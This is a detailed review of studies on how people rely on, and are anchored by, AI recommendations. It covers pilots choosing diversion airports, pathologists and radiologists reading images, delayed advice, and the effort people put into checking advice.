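In the 2024 experiment with professional pilots, Zhang and colleagues compared recommendations with a tool that supports pilots before anything has gone wrong. This was a test of process-oriented support. Thirty-two pilots from four German airlines, with a median of 2,500 flight hours, flew a desktop simulator with the tool on a tablet beside them. All but two were first officers. Eight pilots used each version of the tool:

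| Version | During normal flight | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Off | A table of nearby airports with weather, runways, fuel and flying time |
| Recommendations | Off | The same table, ranked by the AI, with up to three recommended airports |
| Continuous hints | The table, with possible problems such as a wet runway marked in yellow or red | The same table, with the marks adjusted to the type of emergency |
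| Both | As with continuous hints | As with recommendations |

The recommendations version also used colour to mark criteria that an airport barely met or failed. The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand. It added up an airport's scores for each criterion and penalised missing a target more than it rewarded beating one. It used so many criteria that pilots could not trace why an airport came first, just as they could not with a neural network.

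Each pilot went through the same three emergencies while thinking aloud. In the first, an engine failed on the climb out of Geneva towards London, and the tool recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sensible choice. All eight pilots in the recommendations group started from the recommended airports, and only two also considered options of their own. Six of the eight pilots given continuous hints came up with their own options, for instance by looking for airports they knew, as did four of the eight baseline pilots. Thirty of the 32 pilots chose Charles de Gaulle, so the different ways of thinking hardly affected the decision.

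The second emergency was a passenger's heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Four other pilots who had helped prepare the scenarios had said they would go to Faro in Portugal or turn back to Tenerife, so the researchers had the tool recommend Casablanca to see how pilots would react to advice they disliked. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI. It was about ten minutes closer than Faro, and the passenger needed help urgently. Without the group that had no AI, it would have looked as if nearly all the pilots were simply following the tool's advice.

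In the heart attack case, pilots used the same recommendation in different ways. Those who had only recommendations tended to take the top airport and check for reasons to reject it. Pilots with both kinds of support had been able to look over the surrounding airports in normal flight, and many had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened. Six of the eight pilots with both used the recommendation to confirm a plan of their own, compared with two of the eight who had only recommendations. Most pilots with both kinds of support were therefore reasoning forward from the situation rather than backward from the computer's answer.

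This preparation didn't always help. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved, so they had to reorient themselves. Preparation helped even less in the third emergency, which wasn't urgent, because pilots had planned for a quick landing.

These accounts of how pilots reasoned depend on what the pilots said aloud, and some strategies are hard to put into words. Two researchers agreed on a coding scheme, but one of them then coded most of the transcripts alone.

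### The closed airport

In the third emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before a flight from Sharm El Sheikh was due to land there. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But every other flight bound for Hamburg also had to divert, and in the real incident that inspired the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The tool had no information about traffic, and the researchers had told all the pilots that it used only the information in the table. The four pilots who helped to prepare the scenarios had raised the traffic problem without prompting, so professionals could be expected to think of it.

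If a participant brought up traffic, Zhang and colleagues replied that Hanover was already running out of capacity. Anyone who still chose Hanover had therefore not considered traffic, and they counted this as overreliance.

| Pilots out of eight | Baseline | Recommendations | Continuous hints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

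Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely as baseline pilots to choose Hanover. The one-sided p value is 0.02, which makes this the best evidence in the experiment that a ready answer misled experts. The size of the effect is very uncertain, however. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.92, a slight decrease, to 39. A simple correction for comparing three versions with the baseline also raises the p value to about 0.06.

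The experiment doesn't establish that continuous hints are safer than recommendations. Six of eight pilots chose Hanover with recommendations and four of eight with hints, a difference with a p value of about 0.30 by the same test. Three of eight chose it with the combined version, and comparing that with recommendations gives a p value of about 0.16. Neither hints nor the combination differed significantly from the baseline, but with eight pilots per group that is weak evidence that they are harmless. If the true rates were 75% with recommendations and 50% with hints, an ordinary two-sided test would need about 58 pilots per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Professional pilots are hard to recruit, and each one in this study cost €150 for a 90-minute session.

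The reasons pilots gave also complicate the idea that recommendations made them forget about traffic. Only five of the eight baseline pilots gave traffic as a reason for avoiding Hanover. The other two who avoided it preferred Berlin because it was closer, and they never discussed Hanover in depth. Five against two (p ≈ 0.16) is a much smaller difference than six against one. Part of the advantage of having no AI may be that nothing steered those pilots away from Berlin, which the tool had not recommended because its weather was slightly worse.

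Five of the eight pilots in the recommendations group considered the recommended airports, and none of them thought of traffic. The other three ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options, and two of them thought of it. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that forward reasoning helped pilots see beyond the system's limits. It may have, but the pilots chose whether to ignore the recommendations, and those careful enough to do so may also have been more likely to think of traffic.

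The continuous hints caused a different problem. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Baseline pilots, who saw the same runway conditions without colour, dismissed them with a short comment or didn't mention them. Many pilots who saw the red marks also judged the runways safe but found the colour hard to ignore. One said that "red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good", and looked at Hanover for that reason. A tool can evidently narrow the options without recommending any of them, by making some look worse than they are.

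### Speed, and what pilots wanted from the tool

Recommendations did not clearly save time in the emergencies, though saving time is the usual argument for a ready answer. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner on average than baseline pilots, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066). Pilots with continuous hints but no recommendation decided 99 seconds sooner than the baseline, and those with both decided 119 seconds sooner. After the heart attack, pilots with recommendations alone were about as fast as pilots without AI, and pilots with both kinds of support were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.073). When Hamburg closed, the decision was not urgent and the groups took about the same time.

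Zhang and colleagues think recommendations saved less time than expected because pilots had to stop and review them. One baseline pilot predicted this in an interview, saying that a pilot who wanted to question the computer, decide alone and still use everything would "need ages to figure it all out". Pilots who already had a plan could check the recommendation against it quickly.

Thirty of the 32 pilots said they most valued having the information in one place, which even the baseline version gave them. Pilots now collect weather reports, runway data and notices about closures from several sources, and some airlines have them fill in much the same table by hand. AI could still help pilots take in this information, since six found the full table overwhelming and 14 said the colours helped them spot possible problems quickly. Pilots were more divided on recommendations. Seventeen found them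 helpful or wanted them added, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot who had used them described how easily a pilot might think, "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover".

The 2023 interviews help explain why pilots want neither to trust an AI blindly nor to review everything it recommends. Zhang, Storath and colleagues showed professional pilots two mock-ups of a tool for choosing a diversion airport when a passenger has a heart attack. One ranked airports by criteria the pilot had set, and the other highlighted facts the pilot should know. The pilots rejected the idea of working out how far to trust such a tool while making the decision.

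Zhang, Storath and colleagues resolve the apparent contradiction with the idea of appropriation, in which people adapt a tool to their own purposes. Pilots already think during quiet flights about where they would land if something went wrong. If they use a tool for this every day, it becomes familiar before they need it in an emergency. In the later experiment, nine pilots said that having the tool on during normal flight would help them in this way.

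To appropriate a tool, users also need to know what its numbers mean. Seventeen of the 32 pilots in the experiment asked what the system had taken into account, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach, or whether the landing distance allowed for a technical failure. Only three wondered why it had recommended a particular airport. Asking what a tool includes can reveal a missing factor, such as traffic, that an explanation of its ranking would also leave out.

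Some pilots adjusted the tool's criteria when it did not recommend the airport they wanted. If it then recommended that airport, they took this as confirmation, which is a weak check because they had changed the criteria to get that result. One pilot could not get the tool to recommend his choice however he changed the criteria, and this made him reconsider.

Each pilot in the experiment flew alone. Airliners normally have two pilots, and a second pilot might have mentioned the traffic at Hanover. But a colleague can also suggest an answer too early. One pilot said that when a captain names a favourite airport and asks whether anyone objects, usually nobody does. The captain should instead let the first officer speak first. Similarly, several pilots wanted the tool to withhold its recommendation until they had made up their own minds.

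## How suggestions pull judgement in medical image reading

The reporting form for a mammogram already lists the possible answers, so the radiologist doesn't have to come up with options. An AI suggestion can do little to narrow the options the radiologist considers, but it can still pull their judgement towards the suggested answer, an effect called anchoring.

Anchoring is easiest to see when the answer is a number. Suppose a pathologist looks at a tissue sample and estimates that 20% of its cells are tumour cells, while an AI's estimate is 40%. If she gives the two estimates equal weight, she reports 30%:

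final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI's estimate = 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 30

Here *w* is the weight of advice described earlier. The pathologist may have made a harmful mistake even though she did not fully accept the AI's answer of 40%. One method of sequencing tumour DNA requires at least 25% tumour cells. If her own estimate was right, the sample is unsuitable, but if she reports 30%, the laboratory will test it and may miss a mutation that affects the patient's treatment. If her estimate had been 5% and the AI's 25%, the same weight would have given 15%, and the decision would not have changed.

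Moving towards advice can be rational. An AI's estimate usually contains some information, unlike the anchors in the classic anchoring experiments, which had nothing to do with the question. If the pathologist and the AI are about equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will tend to be closer to the truth than either estimate alone.

### Tumour cells, estimated twice

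In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues measured this pull in 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The average error fell from about 14 percentage points without the AI to about 12 with it.

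The researchers then modelled each aided estimate as a weighted average of the expert's earlier estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's estimate (weight 0.44). The AI's weight was 0.48 under time pressure and 0.41 without a countdown.

These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. An expert who ignored the AI and judged the image afresh would not repeat her old estimate exactly. Her old estimate and the AI's are both imperfect measurements of the same true percentage, so a blend of the two would predict her new estimate better than the old one alone. The model would give the AI some weight even if she had never looked at its estimate. The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without AI, which would have shown how large this effect is.

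Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts' estimates crossed the 25% threshold. In 38 of the 560 aided decisions, or 7%, the expert's unaided estimate was on the right side of the threshold and the aided estimate was on the wrong side. In 29 others, the reverse happened. For this decision, switches towards the AI therefore caused slightly more errors than they corrected, even though the estimates became more accurate on average.

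There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without, so time pressure didn't make them more common. In those cases, estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it. But with so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2 by a simple t-test on the published figures).

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

The best-known figures on wrong advice in radiology are much more alarming. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its suggestions were all right for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

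| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the ratings wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a screening programme could mean calling healthy women back for more tests.

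The AI was simulated, and 30% of its suggestions in the main part of the experiment were wrong. The radiologists didn't rate the mammograms without it, as Diagnostic Imaging noted when it covered the study. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore combines the benefit of right suggestions, the harm of wrong ones, and any mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. The fall is so large that wrong suggestions very likely did some harm, but we can't tell from it how many more ratings would have been correct without them.

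The radiologists didn't follow the AI blindly either. They rejected about a fifth of its correct suggestions, or at least gave a different rating.

### Students and professionals reading X-rays

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a real AI that had done well in the laboratory but poorly on X-rays from a hospital. The experiment included 21 examinations of arms and hands, and the AI was right about only 12 of them. Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each assessed up to three examinations, first alone, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence.

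After seeing the AI's diagnosis, students said they changed their minds 33% of the time, compared with 19% for qualified radiographers. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.3 points among qualified radiographers. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13 points among students and 15 points among qualified radiographers. Even this poor AI therefore made both groups slightly more accurate overall, though their trust in it fell during the experiment.

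These changes are rough estimates. Participants gave their first answers for each image but their final answers for each examination, which contained at least two images. A fracture can be visible from one angle and not from another, so accuracy could change between the first and final answers even if everyone ignored the AI. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on their phones, and their accuracy before any AI feedback was only about 52%.

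### Why the rates differ so much

| Experiment | Answer without the AI | How often the AI was right | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | None | 70% of test cases | 20% to 46% of ratings correct |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Two weeks earlier | Accurate on about half the images | Right decisions overturned in 7% of all cases |
| Rainey and colleagues | Immediately before | 57% of examinations | Accuracy 4 to 10 points lower |

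Much of the difference comes from how the studies count errors. The 7% in the pathology experiment is a share of all aided decisions, including those where the AI could not have overturned a right answer because its advice was right or the expert was initially wrong. In the dermatology study of CORA, for example, physicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 2.3% of all decisions, but in 35% of those where they could have done so. The mammography figures cover only cases with wrong suggestions, but they count every wrong rating, whether or not the AI caused it.

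The experiments also gave participants different reasons to trust the AI. Radiologists in the mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions. Participants in the radiography experiment committed to an answer before seeing the suggestion of an AI that was wrong nearly half the time. The format of the answer matters too. A radiologist can copy a BI-RADS category, while a pathologist who is unsure about a percentage can choose a figure between their own estimate and the AI's, and many of these compromises don't move the estimate across a threshold.

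Finally, an AI can only mislead people on cases that they would otherwise get right. CORA's errors tended to fall on questions that physicians also found hard, which limited how many people they could mislead. The radiography AI, by contrast, tended to make errors on examinations that participants found easier. Their first answers were right 62% of the time when the AI was wrong and 49% of the time when it was right. Its errors could therefore change more right answers, but participants also had more knowledge with which to catch them.

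In all three experiments, less experienced people were more inclined to follow the AI. Later eye-tracking work showed that experienced people can be swayed too.

### Where radiologists look when the AI marks a spot

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 breast radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without a commercial AI. Half of the mammograms were from women with cancer. The eye tracker recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI marked suspicious regions and gave each a score from 1 to 100.

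| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Total reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Cancers detected | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% |

The changes in the last three rows were not statistically significant. But the radiologists became better at ranking mammograms by suspicion. The probability that they would rate a random mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without it rose from 0.93 to 0.97.

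Gommers and colleagues conclude that the search became more efficient. In a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Jessie Gommers suggested that low AI scores reassured radiologists about clearly normal cases and high scores prompted a second look. That makes sense when the AI has marked the right spot. But if it misses a cancer, the tumour lies in the part of the breast that now gets less attention. An average over 150 mammograms could hide such losses, because the gains from the AI's correct marks would outweigh them.

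In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) looked for these losses by choosing many cases that a commercial AI had got wrong. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the AI, then again with it six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

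The readers also made slightly fewer fixations on these cases, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as attributing the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But the readers made only about one fewer fixation every half minute, which seems too small a difference to explain such a large drop in detection by itself.

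Readers can miss a cancer because they never look at it, or because they look at it and dismiss it. In many of the additional misses, readers may have noticed something and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. Fixation rates can't confirm or rule this out, because they don't show whether anyone looked at the tumour.

The experiment also included 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the AI, up from 21% without it, which suggests they didn't simply follow the marks. This may be because the AI displayed every region scoring at least 10 out of 100, so a marked region could be only mildly suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, and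 two did with it.

Readers may also have been less willing to call women back in the second round, whatever the AI displayed. That would have raised the share of healthy women they cleared and lowered the share of cancers they detected. Since all ten readers worked without the AI first, the experiment can't rule this out.

### More looking doesn't always mean more care

In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite change in gaze. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes that supposedly came from an AI, then reread them without the boxes at least two weeks later. Where a box correctly marked a nodule, they took 4.9 seconds longer with the boxes than without, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. They also reached the nodule sooner. Some of the extra time and coverage may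 be because the radiologists always read with the boxes first and may have hurried when rereading the images.

One of the three radiologists agreed with the boxes on about 95% of the X-rays. On 12 X-rays with a nodule but no box, this radiologist was right about eight with the boxes turned off and two with them turned on. The other two radiologists did at least as well on these X-rays with the boxes on as with them off. On another 12 X-rays, which were clear but had a false box, the first radiologist's correct answers fell from seven to two when the boxes were on. Yet on X-rays with correct boxes, this radiologist looked at more of the lungs when the boxes were on. An average across readers can therefore hide one who follows nearly every suggestion, and measuring how much of the lungs each reader looks at wouldn't be enough to identify that reader.

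Whether it helps readers to look less at unmarked areas depends on how often the AI misses something. Suppose it misses 10 of 100 cancers and readers respond as they did in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. They would find about seven of those ten without the AI and about four with it, or three fewer. They would still find more cancers overall with the AI if its marks helped them find more than three additional cancers among the other 90. In the 60-case test set, the AI had missed 14 of 40 cancers, a far higher share than a useful screening tool should miss.

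The best evidence on the overall effect comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. Many overlooked tumours would eventually be diagnosed between screening rounds, but cancers diagnosed then were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without). The radiologists may still have missed some cancers because the AI didn't mark them, but the cancers it helped them find appear to have outweighed those misses.

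### Showing the advice later

If seeing the AI's answer first pulls a reader's judgement, one remedy is to have the reader decide first, a form of cognitive forcing. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's answers with each X-ray. The other recorded provisional answers, then saw the AI's and could revise their own.

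Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they rarely revised their answers when it disagreed. Although the AI was more accurate than the radiologists who saw its answers straight away, they gained only a little from following it more because they also adopted its mistakes. Deciding first therefore changed how often radiologists followed the AI, but there is little sign that it made them better at telling when to follow it.

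The timing of the advice made little difference for findings that could threaten the animal's life, perhaps because radiologists check those carefully regardless of the AI's answer. Radiologists who decided before seeing the advice didn't take longer overall, which surprised the researchers. But they found the AI less useful, and they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Their lower interest in a second opinion is a possible drawback, because disagreeing with an accurate AI is a good reason to ask someone else.

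People who answer before seeing a recommendation may keep their first answer whether it is right or wrong. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants decided whether patients in simulated emergencies needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery, and a recommendation appeared partway through each case. When the recommendation was wrong, participants kept 29 of their 31 correct first answers and corrected only one of their 27 incorrect ones. In another 12 cases, participants hadn't answered by the time the wrong recommendation appeared, and they got six right. That is about the same success rate as for the earlier answers, but participants chose when to answer, so the comparison isn't a fair test of timing.

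A newer experiment outside medicine compared several ways of delaying advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked members of the public whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. When people could choose whether to see its answer, they asked for it in 27% of cases and were more likely to follow it than when it appeared automatically. Their overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

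In another version, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 84% of the time (relative self-reliance). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched 59% of the time (relative AI reliance). This suggests that people could often tell good advice from bad, but they were not significantly more accurate overall than when the AI's answer appeared alongside the photographs.

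The delay led to more mistakes when the AI was wrong. The published figures imply that people got about 38% of those cases wrong with delayed advice and 28% with immediate advice. With delayed advice, people's first answer repeated the AI's mistake in 26% of the cases, so they saw no advice and had no reason to look again. In a further 12%, they changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong advice. Counting only that 12% makes the delay look safer than it was. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance but may cause people to miss correct advice, so the better choice depends on the task.

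Some radiologists recommend deciding first anyway. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output, calling this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring. Patients may prefer it too. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people who read about imaginary consultations were put off by diagnostic AI unless the doctor had formed a judgement before looking at its output.

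Hospital software can make that order hard to keep. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a system that tagged mammograms as "normal" in the list of waiting cases, so radiologists could see the tag before opening an image. Some radiologists read all the tagged cases in the AI-supported viewer and then switched to different software for the rest.

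## Why people put less effort into checking recommendations

A radiologist who carefully rereads every mammogram that the software has marked as normal will nearly always end up agreeing with it. Most of that work changes nothing, so skipping some of it isn't obviously a mistake. We can treat checking as a choice, in which it makes sense to check a recommendation when

chance that the AI is wrong × chance of catching the error × value of correcting it > effort of checking

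Suppose a doctor needs three minutes to check a treatment recommendation, and her checks catch half of the wrong ones. She would spend up to an hour to correct a mistake. Checking is then worthwhile if the AI is wrong more than 10% of the time, because at that error rate the average benefit of a check equals the time it takes (0.10 × 0.5 × 60 minutes = 3 minutes). The table applies this rule to three versions of the AI.

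| AI's error rate | Expected benefit of a check | Does she check? | Mistakes left in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3.6 minutes | Yes | 6 |
| 8% | 2.4 minutes | No | 8 |
| 4% | 1.2 minutes | No | 4 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 12% to 8%, the final decisions get worse because the doctor stops checking. She still considers herself better off, because she saves 300 minutes of checking and counts the two extra mistakes as equivalent to only 120 minutes of her time. Her patients may disagree with that tradeoff. If the hospital values a correction at two hours of her time, checking is worthwhile whenever the AI is wrong more than 5% of the time, so she should keep checking the AI with the 8% error rate.

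The rule is a simplification. A doctor who checks may also overrule correct advice, which makes checking less valuable. She also has to guess the AI's error rate, and she is unlikely to do the calculation. Economists who study mental effort assume only that people roughly weigh the effort against the benefit, often without noticing.

### Changing the effort and the reward

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used this kind of reasoning to argue that overreliance is a strategic choice rather than an unavoidable flaw in how people think. They tested the idea by asking 731 people recruited online to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also marked its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through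 a wall, so people could see the mistake by tracing it.

The results mostly fit the account. When people saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Marking the path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, where solving the maze unaided took the most work. Written directions ("left, up, right") were much harder to follow than a marked path, and people who got them accepted about as many wrong answers as people who got no path. In one version, the marked path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who used it accepted a wrong answer.

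Another experiment gave the clearest sign that people choose how carefully to check. In it, 114 people solved the largest mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when the bonus was higher. The mazes and the AI were the same for both bonuses, so people must have been able to check more carefully than they did for 1 cent.

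Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how many credits people would give up to make checking easier. Participants could solve a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits, or with both the answer and a path for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment until people had no clear preference between the two options. People gave up about 17 more credits for a marked path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a marked path than for written directions.

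These experiments did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they don't test whether people check a more accurate AI less. Their overreliance rate also includes people who would have picked the same wrong exit without the AI. Few medical recommendations come with anything a doctor could check as conclusively as a path through a maze, which is clearly wrong if it crosses a wall.

### When checking takes only a glance

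The students' behavior in the flight simulator experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 is harder to explain as a sensible choice. They followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges would have exposed every error. In Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Linda Skitka explained this by saying that "people like to take short cuts".

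If the students were saving effort, it is unclear what they used it for. Skitka found that those with the aid were no better at keeping the moving target in position, the task that needed constant attention, and both groups rated the work as equally difficult. Still, looking away from the target may have made it harder to keep in position, and because the students took part for course credit, they probably had little to gain from catching a mistake.

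The students' questionnaire answers fit the cost-benefit account better. Students who thought that the aid often gave wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility followed more (0.66). These students may have valued catching errors less because they saw it as the computer's job. But the students answered the questionnaire after the flights, so those who had caught the aid's mistakes would have reported more of them.

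Professional pilots have made similar errors. Aviation Today describes a simulator test in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They evidently didn't act on a policy they had thought through and agreed with.

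Reminders to check did not reduce errors in a second experiment by Skitka, in which 144 students flew either alone or in pairs. The researchers tried adding the word "Verify" to every instruction and telling students during training that they must verify. Having a second person on board didn't help either, though the co-pilots were also busy with multiplication problems. Students did follow fewer wrong instructions when they were told that people tend to rely too much on such aids and what kinds of errors result. They followed 2.6 of the six on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but missed just as many events that the aid had failed to announce.

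One possible reason is that the explanation made errors seem more likely, while the word "Verify" gave students no new reason to look. It may also be easier to check an instruction that has just appeared than to keep watching the gauges when the aid gives none.

### Better decisions without learning

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people engaged cognitively with an AI's advice by measuring what they learned from it. Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. Each fact, for instance that avocados are high in fat, came up in three questions. Participants answered the first and third without help, and sometimes had help from a simulated AI on the second.

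The table compares three kinds of help with a condition in which people learned only whether their answers were correct. Each score is the share of the possible improvement that people made since the first question. For example, someone who goes from 50% to 67% correct scores about 0.34.

| Experiment | Help on the second question | Score on the second question | Score on the third question |
|---|---|---|---|
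| 1 | Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 1 | None | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 2 | Own answer, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 2 | None | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 3 | Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 3 | None | 0.16 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's decisions while they had it, but people who saw a recommendation with an explanation learned no more than people who had no help. People did learn when they saw the same explanations as feedback after answering, so the explanations weren't too hard to learn from. They also learned when they got an explanation without a recommendation and had to work out the answer themselves. A repeat of this experiment with new participants had the same result.

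People who were given an answer seem to have taken it and paid little attention to the reason. Another possible explanation is that people read feedback on their own answers more carefully than advice from a computer. The screen layout may also have mattered, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when there was no recommendation and to the recommended meal when there was one.

The AI in these experiments was always right, so people lost no accuracy by ignoring its reasons. They didn't know it was always right, because the instructions had warned them that it could be wrong. The participants were also members of the public whose answers had no consequences, and they were tested within minutes, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether experts lose skills over months or years.

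### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied whether people check an AI less when it is better. He began with a mathematical model of a recruiter who sees an AI's signal about a candidate. The recruiter can follow the signal or spend an amount of effort, *C*, to find out for certain whether the candidate is good. Investigating is worth the effort only if the probability that the candidate is good, given the signal, is between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1, for example, the recruiter investigates when the probability is between 10% and 90%, and otherwise follows the AI.

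This recruiter makes no mistakes if the AI is useless, because they investigate everyone, or if it is perfect, because they can follow it without investigating anyone. If the AI is somewhere in between, some of its signals are strong enough that the recruiter follows them without investigating, but turn out to be wrong. Making the AI more precise can therefore lead to worse decisions, as in the doctor's case above.

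In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and had to choose candidates on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua could tell which choices were right. Each recruiter had no AI, a weaker AI, a better AI or a perfect one, and knew which kind they had. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time on the applications, were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, and made more accurate assessments than those with the better AI. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of these differences.

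The difference in accuracy was small, though. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated the following figures from the published results, assuming those results come from a linear regression.

| Recruiters had | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

On a measure that also took recruiters' confidence into account, the weaker AI's advantage was only just statistically significant. Collins doubts that this advantage would replicate, but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. The cause of the differences is also unclear, because the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the better AI had been performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and that the weaker one had been performing "well" with "some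 mistakes".

The accuracy figures also don't fit the idea that recruiters stopped paying attention. Recruiters who simply followed the better AI would have been right 85% of the time. Those who used it were right 74.4% of the time, so they must have overruled correct recommendations on more than a tenth of the applications. In the model, a weaker AI leads to better decisions because people catch its errors. In the experiment, recruiters would have had to cut the weaker AI's error rate from 25% to below 15% to beat someone who blindly followed the better one, but they only cut it to 24.6%. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people put less effort into checking a better AI, but not that this is why their decisions were worse.

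### Hard cases, where people can't judge the advice

People also have less reason to check a recommendation if they are unlikely to spot an error, and they are least likely to spot one in difficult cases. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes two experiments on this. In one, 200 people read short biographies and decided each person's occupation with help from an AI. The researchers treated a biography as difficult if participants disagreed about it. In the other, 34 people identified images while the researchers used EEG to estimate their mental workload.

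In both experiments, people relied on the AI much less appropriately when decisions were difficult. People often knew the answer to easy decisions, or had some idea of it, so they could use the recommendation as a second opinion. When a decision was difficult, they had little else to go on, and Zhang and Reicherts write that users then "have little choice but to rely" on the recommendation.

Some of this increase in overreliance may come from how the researchers measured it, because more people would have been wrong on hard cases even without the AI. It may also be reasonable for someone who has no idea of the answer to follow an AI that is usually correct.

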